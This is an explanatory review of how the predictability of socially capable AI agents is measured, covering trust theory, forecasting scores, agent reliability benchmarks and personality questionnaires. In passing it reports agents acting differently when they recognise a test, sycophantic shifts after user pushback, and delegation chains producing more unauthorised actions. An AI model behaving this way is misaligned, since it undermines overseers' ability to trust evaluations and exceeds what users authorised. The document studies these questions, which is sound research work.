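# Measuring how predictable socially capable AI systems are, and whether the measures can support trust

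## What predictability contributes to trust, and how a measure of it is tested

Predictability is how accurately an observer can forecast a stated aspect of a system's behaviour, from stated information, before seeing that behaviour. It has become more important as artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to bargain, divide tasks among themselves, answer customers and check one another's output. Such systems are socially capable, meaning that they can model other agents, communicate, negotiate, cooperate and respond to norms. Researchers have tried to forecast their behaviour with reliability scores, personality questionnaires, economic games, contests with unfamiliar partners and simulations of whole populations. Whether a successful forecast is a reason to trust a system depends on what trust is and how carefully the forecast was checked.

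### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude one party takes towards another, and trustworthiness is the property of the other party that makes relying on it warranted. Ideally the two go together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* puts it, but they may not.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This definition is much used in the study of organisations. The paper traces trustworthiness to three qualities: ability, which is skill in a particular domain; benevolence, which is wanting to do the truster good apart from any profit in it; and integrity, which is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. In the paper's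 example, an employee is choosing a mentor. A skilled and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might report a confessed mistake because the company would benefit, while a kind but clumsy one might do real damage by telling the wrong person.

For AI, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) replaces these qualities with a contract, meaning any stated behaviour that the user counts on. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does, which requires that they have something to lose. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by secretly making the system worse and checking whether people's trust falls. Trust caused by an attractive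 interface, for example, would not fall.

They also describe an example in which predictability gives a user grounds for trust. A classifier sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals a pattern in its errors, so the user can tell which kinds of case it is likely to get right. Its accuracy has not changed, but the user now has good reason to trust it on some cases and ignore it on others. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on the opposite mistakes, trusting a system too much or too little, back to the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s, whose users sometimes followed plainly wrong advice.

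Reliance is weaker than trust. People rely on a shelf to hold a vase, and if it gives way they feel disappointed, not betrayed. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds. For Annette Baier, it is dependence on the other's goodwill, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. For Katherine Hawley, it is a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on the colleague, but the colleague has made no commitment to feed me, so I have no right to feel betrayed on a day when there are none. Paul Faulkner allows for "predictive trust", which is reliance plus a belief that the other will deliver. Jacovi and colleagues resist the word "reliance" for AI because people attribute intentions to these systems, whether or not they should. Whichever word is right, a forecasting score bears most directly on Faulkner's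 predictive trust, because it is evidence about what a system will do and only indirectly about why.

### Choosing what to predict

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as how far one can anticipate key "validity indicators" of AI systems and of the people and tasks around them. A validity indicator is a measurable outcome that somebody cares about, such as correctness, safety, a game score or the time a system takes. In the simplest case the definition has a formula, for unpredictability:

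Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s is the system and u is the user. V is the indicator and v is its observed value. The predictor p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible values of V, and S is a penalty for the distance between those probabilities and the outcome. F is the set of predictors that are feasible to build, and Q is the average penalty of the best predictor in F.

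How predictable a system is depends on who or what is predicting it and the information they have. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a formula with that one variable predicts them well. Predicting the failures of two others requires both windingness and fog. No simple formula using those variables works for the last two. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell the cars apart, even though some of them fail under predictable conditions.

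One reason to forecast an indicator rather than the whole output is that a full forecast would make the system redundant. Someone who asks for a marketing speech wants one they could not have written out beforehand, and the useful forecast is whether it will stay inoffensive and sell the product. Similarly, anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* observes that as a program gets stronger, we become more sure that it will win and less sure of its next move.

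A system's outputs can also be easy to predict when its errors are not. For example, a classifier that gives every case the same label has wholly predictable outputs, but forecasting where it will be wrong is as hard as the original classification problem.

### Not sufficient, and necessary only in part

Predictability alone does not make a system trustworthy, though practitioners often treat the two as nearly the same thing. Respondents in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who work in fields from insurance to subsea vehicles, converged on a definition of trustworthiness built around predictable and repeatable outcomes. But an agent that betrays its partner at every opportunity is also perfectly predictable. In the formula above, a system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because the constant forecast "it will fail" is never wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*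 therefore recommends weighing predictability against how well the system performs, rather than maximising it alone.

Mayer and colleagues made the same point about people. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, so nobody brings the boss bad news. They add that good behaviour may be predictable only because of outside controls, in which case the forecast fails when the controls are removed. Accurate forecasts of bad behaviour cannot justify trust, but they are still useful because they justify distrust and help people decide when to stay away.

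Whether trust requires predictability is harder to settle. Trusting someone usually means leaving them some discretion, and an able and benevolent partner will use it in ways one did not foresee. For example, a negotiator sent to get a lower price may come back with a longer contract that suits everyone better. *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that trust would be unnecessary with a fully predictable and manageable system. People sometimes trust even without a confident forecast, as when parents lend a teenager the car in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible.

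These examples show that one can trust an agent without predicting its means, but not that one can do so without any forecast of the result, at least where the trust is supposed to rest on evidence. The employer of the surprising negotiator still expected the negotiator not to take a bribe. The chess case is also easier than most, because everyone knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. When an agent's aims are in doubt, great skill makes the outcome less certain, because nobody knows what the agent will use that skill for. So people must be able to predict, as reliably as the stakes demand, whether the system will keep the particular contract.

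That contract usually concerns a system's dispositions (what it tends to do when it could do otherwise) rather than its capabilities (what it is able to do). *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the same distinction but uses the word "propensity" for disposition. Two agents may be equally able to deceive but differ widely in how often they do it, and a test of their best performance will not distinguish them. In Mayer's terms, capability tests provide evidence about ability, while benevolence and integrity are closer to dispositions.

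### What social capability adds

An agent's behaviour towards others is hard to forecast because it depends partly on what the others do. For example, an agent that begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move will cooperate in all 100 rounds with a partner that always cooperates, but only in the first round with a partner that never does. The agent's rule is very simple, yet its average behaviour with one partner would badly mislead someone trying to predict its behaviour with the other. A useful measure would instead estimate the agent's response function, which is the probability of each action given what its partners have done.

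Real response functions can depend on the order of events as well as their number. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how much AI agents check the work of another agent that sometimes fails. Clustered failures entrenched suspicion far more than the same number of scattered ones, and some models began to re-check components that had never failed. The failing partner followed a fixed script, and a partner that responded to being checked might produce a different pattern.

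Agents and people also react to being tested or predicted. Suppose a company publishes a forecast that its purchasing agent will settle at 80. Sellers who read it will hold out for 80, and if the company then changes the agent's instructions, publishing the forecast will have made it wrong. Test results can be inaccurate too, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this matters most in open settings, where past behaviour is the only evidence available and is easy to manipulate. Inside one organisation, the owner knows where each agent came from, and between partner organisations an agreement can bind the owners.

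Testing agents individually is not enough to predict how a group of them will behave. Suppose ten agents each do their part of a joint task correctly 90% of the time, and the task fails if any one of them fails. If their failures are independent, the group succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If all ten are copies of one model and fail on the same occasions, the group succeeds 90% of the time. Testing each agent alone would give the same results in both cases. When members influence one another, a small change in one member can make an even larger difference to the outcome. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one other instead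 needs two, only the first person riots.

### Five standard games

Much of the evidence on social dispositions comes from a few games that economists and psychologists devised to study people. These games are useful because the payoffs are known and the choices are easy to count.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets none. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices, which makes their behavior more interesting to forecast. Frequent cooperation can be a bad sign in these games. The Cooperative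 AI Foundation warns that an agent that cooperates unconditionally can be exploited, and that few people would want to deploy it.

The trust game has an investor and a trustee. The investor starts with, say, 10 coins and sends any number of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the coins sent, and the trustee returns any amount. An investor who expects nothing back will send nothing, and both players then miss the gains from tripling. Researchers commonly use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness, although an investor may also send money out of generosity or because they enjoy gambling.

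In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 coins and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about coins would accept even one. But people often reject low offers, so a sensible proposer has to predict which offers the responder will find insulting.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split, as they could in the ultimatum game. Because the divider has no rejection to fear, comparing the split with the same player's ultimatum offers helps to separate generosity from caution.

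Public goods games are played in groups. Four players might each have 20 tokens and decide privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.4 to its contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If one player free rides by contributing nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20.

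### Checking a forecast

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in 90. The forecast "it always cooperates" is right 90% of the time but misses all ten betrayals, the only rounds in which a warning would have helped.

Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts only hits and misses. Log loss also takes into account the forecaster's probabilities. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over the rounds, so lower is better. A forecaster who says "90% likely to cooperate" every time has a loss of 0.105 for each cooperative round and 2.303 for each betrayal, an average of 0.325. For one who says 99%, the loss is lower on cooperative rounds but so much higher on betrayals that the average rises to 0.470. A forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong even once has an infinite loss.

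Now suppose the partner defected just before 15 of the 100 rounds, and nine of the ten betrayals fell in those 15. A forecaster who uses this pattern can put the chance of cooperation at 40% after the partner defects and about 99% otherwise.

| Forecast of cooperation | Rounds called correctly | Betrayals foreseen | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain in every round | 90 | 0 of 10 | infinite |
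| 90% in every round | 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.325 |
| 40% after a partner's defection, about 99% otherwise | 93 | 9 of 10 | 0.155 |

The forecasts are correct in three more rounds, and log loss falls by half. The user gets a warning before nine of the ten betrayals, but also gets six false alarms. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would not have revealed the difference. The forecaster who says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated, because the agent cooperated 90% of the time, but cannot tell which rounds are dangerous.

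Randomness in a choice limits how low any forecaster's average loss can be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates that if a choice is like the toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even a forecaster who knows that probability has an average log loss of 0.61.

The last row of the table looks better than it should because the 40% and the 99% came from the same 100 rounds that supplied the score. With enough details to choose from, one can always find some pattern in past betrayals, so the score needs a held-out test, on situations, partners or groups that played no part in building the predictor. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts behaviour that was not used to produce it. What the test shows depends on what is held out. Later rounds against the same partner are an easy test, a new partner is harder, and a new game is harder still. *Agent psychometrics*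 (2026), a study of AI coding agents, distinguishes tests on new tasks, on new combinations of a model with a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps), and on an entirely new benchmark.

A held-out score means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that the proposed method has to beat. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), also about coding agents, uses a statistical model to forecast the share of tasks solved in 36 held-out runs. Each run combined an AI model and a scaffold that had both appeared in other runs, but never together. The forecasts missed by 7.4 percentage points on average, which was better than a simple additive rule (13.7) but slightly worse than the average of the same AI model's other runs (7.2).

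An elaborate method sometimes predicts better than simple ones, but the gain can be small. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reproduces results from Burnell and colleagues on agents attempting navigation tasks in a simulated arena. They measured predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always predicting the most common result scored 0.453. Using the average success rate of all agents scored 0.248, and using each agent's own average scored 0.176. A predictor with every available detail of the task scored 0.148. The two simple averages account for most of the improvement, and the elaborate predictor lowered the score by only another 0.028.

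Even a well-tested record of an agent's behaviour can fail to predict what it will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about a competent agent that always picks the action it believes best. In one example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments and must choose between them for new patients, whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two models of the world can agree on everything the observer has seen but disagree about which treatment is better for these patients. One gives the first treatment an expected score of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4. No amount of data from the old setting can show which model the AI uses, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Prediction improves when the new condition was already common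 in the old data, and the observer can then sometimes prove that the agent will avoid a particular action. For a social agent, a partner unlike any it has met may be a new condition of this kind.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes that evaluations before deployment often fail to predict performance in real work. This is partly because the system may have changed between evaluation and use. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, including its prompts, tools and guardrails, so a score for the model alone may not apply to the deployed system.

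Researchers who claim that a measure makes a socially capable system predictable therefore have to state exactly what they predicted, what information they predicted it from, what observed behaviour they checked the forecast against, and which simple baseline they compared it with.

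## Agent reliability scores: repeated runs and stated confidence

An agent's average success rate is only a rough guide to whether it will succeed at a particular task. A user can learn which tasks to give an agent that solves the same 60% every time, but experience won't help them choose tasks for an agent that has a 60% chance of solving each one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces twelve scores to tell such agents apart. The scores borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how equipment fails as well as how often.

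The scores fall into four groups. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user rewords the request. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. Predictability here means only whether the agent's stated confidence in its own success matches its results.

The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first version, from February 2026, covered 14. The researchers tested each model on two benchmarks. The first consists of 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline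 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

They ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how a model picks its words. The remaining differences between runs come from sources such as rounding and server load. Agents running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

### Consistency between runs

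The main consistency score concerns outcomes:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a given task, and the sum runs over all the tasks. A task that the agent solves half the time contributes 0, and one that it solves 90% of the time contributes 0.8², or 0.64. A task that it never solves contributes (−1)², or 1, the same as one that it always solves. The researchers intended this because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability.

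The formula in the February version had a mistake, which four readers independently pointed out. It gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of the current 0.36. Consistency scores from February are therefore not comparable with later ones.

Using few runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A coin toss should score 0, but its average score is 0.2 over five tosses and 0.33 over three, because a few tosses sometimes all land the same way.

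On Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the tasks but tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. An agent that solved 34.4% had an outcome consistency of only 0.58. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. An agent handling a purchase might charge the customer's card before checking the stock in one run and after checking it in another. Both runs can end well, but if the agent charges the card first and is interrupted before it checks the stock, the customer could be left paying for an item that isn't there.

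### Confidence as a forecast

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its answer was correct. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well these ratings separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every success ranked above every failure, and 0.5 means the ranking was no better than chance.

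Suppose an agent succeeds at two tasks, with confidences of 90 and 60, and fails at two others, with confidences of 70 and 40. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher confidence in every pair except 60 and 70, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so 9, 6, 7 and 4 would give the same result. As percentages, those would be far too low for an agent that succeeded at half its tasks, which is why the paper scores calibration separately.

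In the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton University team's online table of results, agents' average AUROC over the two benchmarks ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ties for the lowest AUROC. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning they estimate more accurately how often they succeed. But on GAIA their AUROC has not improved, and in some it has fallen, so they are no better at recognising which answers are wrong.

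A simple baseline ignores the agent's stated confidence and forecasts its average success rate every time. The table compares the agent's confidence with this baseline using 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's pages on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, except for the last column, which follows from the success rates.

| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency | AUROC | Forecast from stated confidence | Forecast from average success rate |
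|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.720 | 0.844 | 0.837 |

For the two older models, the agent's stated confidence was a worse forecast than its average success rate. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was off by an average of 67 percentage points, and the model tended to be more confident when it failed. GPT-5.5's confidence scored only 0.007 better than its average success rate, though the comparison slightly favours the success rate because it is calculated from the same runs it forecasts. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's margin was somewhat larger, at 0.80 against 0.77.

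These success rates are consistent with three runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks, or 78 runs in all, but not with the five runs per task in the paper's protocol. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and got the same result every time on each of the other 21.

Stated confidence is also of limited use because the agent reports it after acting. It can help a user decide whether to check finished work, but it comes too late for someone deciding whether to delegate the task, or for a company whose agent has already issued a refund.

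### Reliability and accuracy

More accurate agents are generally more reliable, but reliability varies much less than accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

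Even this modest rise probably overstates the improvement. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately so that a good average doesn't obscure rare disasters. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the least and most reliable agents, rising from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. But the predictability score is the Brier score from the table above, and an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. Such an agent can raise its predictability score just by solving more tasks, without getting better at predicting when it will fail.

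The high robustness scores come partly from an easy test. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, but in their published pseudocode, the testing software retries each failed call up to three times. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in a failure that the agent had to handle. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for agents than the failed calls did.

The scores also do not carry over well from one kind of work to another. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 agents on τ-bench and eighth on GAIA, and Princeton University's page on the agent lists its consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their scores could have helped people anticipate several real failures, including a New York City chatbot that gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. This is plausible, but they matched the scores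 to the failures afterwards, rather than scoring a group of agents and then waiting to see which ones caused incidents.

### Replacing "succeeded" with "cooperated"

A few of the scores concern social behaviour. In τ-bench, a language model checked whether the agent had followed the airline's rules, including whether it gave way to emotional appeals, threats to complain or false claims of authority. GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 94% of its runs, and Claude 3 Haiku broke none in 36%. This is useful evidence of whether an agent follows norms when a customer pushes it to break them. But the agent gains nothing by cheating the customer, so the test cannot show what it would do if cheating benefited it.

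The consistency formula applies to a game such as the prisoner's dilemma if p is the share of runs in which the agent cooperated. An agent that always betrays its partner (p = 0) gets a perfect score of 1, and so does one that always cooperates (p = 1). If the agent that always betrays also truthfully says it has no chance of cooperating, its stated confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Its AUROC is undefined because there are no cooperative runs to compare with the betrayals. Rabanser and colleagues accept the general point that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

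A consistency score for social behaviour means little until the researcher has said what counts as the same situation. Suppose an agent copies its partner's last move, and the partner cooperated just before half of the runs and defected just before the other half. If the researcher counts all the runs as one task, the agent cooperates half the time and scores 0. If the researcher treats the partner's last move as part of the task, there are two tasks, and the agent scores 1 because it does the same thing every time in each.

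Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. The case against consistency is stronger in competitive games, where opponents can exploit it. If a penalty taker always shoots to the left, goalkeepers will learn to dive that way.

A social version of these tests would have to vary at least the partner, the payoffs and the history between the players. The partner might be generous, vindictive or a copy of the agent. An agent that keeps its word when betrayal would gain it two points may break it for two hundred, and it may treat a stranger differently from a partner who cheated it ten rounds ago. Four partners, three sets of payoffs and three histories give 36 situations, or 180 runs if each situation is run five times. The researcher could leave out one partner, forecast the agent's behaviour with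 that partner from the remaining runs, and check whether the forecast is more accurate than one based only on the agent's average rate of cooperation.

### Separating the agent from the task and the partner

An agent's results vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and the same task can turn out differently when repeated. For pass-or-fail results, the two parts add up exactly:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across tasks

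Here p̄ is the agent's overall success rate. The left side is the total variation, and the average of p(1 − p) is the part that arises between runs of the same task. This average equals (1 − C)/4, where C is the consistency score. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the total is 0.163 and the part between runs is 0.043, or about a quarter. Correcting for having only three runs of each task raises the share to about two fifths. The rest comes from differences between tasks, which a user could learn to anticipate.

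Repeated runs are harder to interpret when the agent has a partner, because the partner may vary too. In τ-bench, a model simulates the customers, so when an agent helps a customer in one run and fails in the next, the customer may have said something different. Researchers can remove this variation by giving the partner a fixed script, but then the partner no longer reacts to the agent. Alternatively, they can pair every agent with every partner and repeat each pairing several times.

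The second design can reveal patterns that averages hide. Suppose one agent cooperates 90% of the time with partner X and 10% with partner Y, while another agent does the reverse. Each agent cooperates half the time, and each partner receives cooperation half the time, so neither average helps predict a particular encounter. But someone who knows how often each pair cooperates can predict it with 90% accuracy.

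Rabanser and colleagues leave the reliability of groups of agents to future work. Two papers from later in 2026 address the subject more generally. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, class consistency and robustness with navigation and tool use, as parts of how an agent interacts with its environment. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say more about groups. They argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For a purchasing agent, the failure might be breaking an agreed price, and the conditions might be orders below a certain size from sellers it has dealt with before. The evidence is no longer valid once somebody significantly changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

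In experiments where agents delegated work down a chain of command, longer chains led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. In those cases, a reliability score based only on task success would have risen as the agents' conduct got worse.

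## Personality questionnaires compared with what models do

Testing an agent in dozens of situations takes far more work than asking it to describe itself. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure people's personalities and values. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, hoping to learn from the scores how a model tends to behave.

### How a model takes a personality test

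Many personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience. The respondent rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A trait's score is the average rating of its statements, with the ratings reversed for statements that describe the opposite of the trait. Value questionnaires work similarly, and the best known cover ten basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, security and power.

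To test a model, a researcher puts a statement and the rating scale into a prompt, then either has the model write a rating or looks up which rating it assigns the highest probability. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used the second method on 18 models and presented each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. To make the answers vary as they would among people, they combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the scale, giving 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

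A questionnaire is reliable if its measurements are consistent. One common check is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Here k is the number of statements about a trait and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. With an average correlation of 0.5, ten statements give an alpha of 0.91 and thirty give 0.97, so a test can become more reliable just by getting longer.

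A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named after. Scores on two tests of agreeableness should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and much less with scores on a test of extraversion (discriminant validity). Scores should also be related to outcomes that theory links to the trait, such as less aggression in agreeable people (criterion validity). When the outcome is later behaviour, this is called predictive validity.

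### Evidence in favour of the questionnaires

Models trained to follow instructions did well on many of these checks. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model, had average reliability scores in the mid to high 0.90s, while a model of the same size without that training had scores from −0.55 to 0.67 on alpha, one measure of reliability. In the two best models, scores from two Big Five questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90.

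However, the outcomes used to check criterion validity were scores on 11 more questionnaires. A model could pass by responding consistently to words like "kind" and "aggressive", whatever it does elsewhere. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this problem and added a writing task. They prompted four models to write social media posts as personas with a trait set at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. An automated tool rated the personality expressed in the posts. The ratings correlated with the personas' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

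But the same prompt shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious will describe itself as anxious and write anxious posts. The requested trait level alone correlated with the posts at an average of 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. The comparison with the questionnaire is inexact because these figures cover only the prompts aimed at each trait, but it suggests that someone who knew the prompt would hardly need the questionnaire. The test is good evidence that a model has adopted a persona, but it doesn't show whether a model's ordinary score predicts its ordinary behaviour.

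### Comparing the scores with replies to real requests

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested ordinary questionnaire scores on eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They gave each model two questionnaires on values (40 and 21 statements) and two on the Big Five personality traits (44 and 10 statements).

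To measure behaviour, they used 104 real requests and dilemmas from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each came with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had completed the short questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. If people who valued benevolence tended to identify with a reply, with a correlation of at least 0.30, the reply counted as benevolent. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply:

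score(c) = average over requests of [average log P(reply | request) for replies tagged c]

Here c is a value or trait. They ranked each model's values and traits by these scores and compared that order with the order from the questionnaires. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
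| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and probable replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and probable replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

One explanation is that models can identify what a statement measures. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, and a model that recognises such statements can rate them all alike without being inclined to forgive. Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value. The average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires but only 0.09 for the realistic replies.

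The researchers tested this explanation by making the statements less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait a statement belonged to explained 49% of the variation in ratings on the original Big Five questionnaire and 24% on the rewritten one. The drop for values was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and occurred in only five of the eight models.

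Reply probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour, since they depend on a reply's length and wording as well as the values it expresses. Replies with the same tag were no more alike in probability than randomly grouped ones, so noise may account for some of the disagreement with the questionnaires. But correcting for length did not eliminate the disagreement. In people, questionnaire scores helped predict which replies new participants would identify with, so the replies carry some information about values.

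### Comparing the scores with behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how models rated themselves with what they did in tasks adapted from psychology. The researchers gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Other tasks measured social stereotyping and whether a model's confidence in its factual answers was accurate and consistent. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model about a moral dilemma, then asked again after a user had disagreed with its answer. They ran each test 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

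Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. The 52% figure measures resemblance to people rather than predictability, since a trait that reliably predicted the opposite of what it predicts in people would still be useful to a forecaster. The 24% figure is a bigger problem for prediction, because for most pairs of trait and task, the trait gave no detectable information about behaviour.

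Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. This changed the models' self-ratings so much that the ratings strongly predicted which models had received the instruction (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The models' sycophancy barely predicted it (0.03).

This comparison may be too strict, because broad traits only weakly predict specific behaviour in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn cards over carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intentions and behaviour for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, similar to the figure for people. Scores on the Big Five personality traits still did not predict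 the models' behaviour.

When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, apparently because the model had been responding to the earlier part of the conversation. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Questioning a model before deploying it is like the separate-conversation test, in which only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation.

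### Why a stable score can fail to predict

Training can change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour to match. A model can become more likely to say "I am considerate" without becoming more likely to act considerately, because the two are responses to different prompts. Han and colleagues found that Big Five self-ratings varied 40% less in instruction-tuned models than in their untuned counterparts. Song and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores from realistic replies rose in seven and fell in five.

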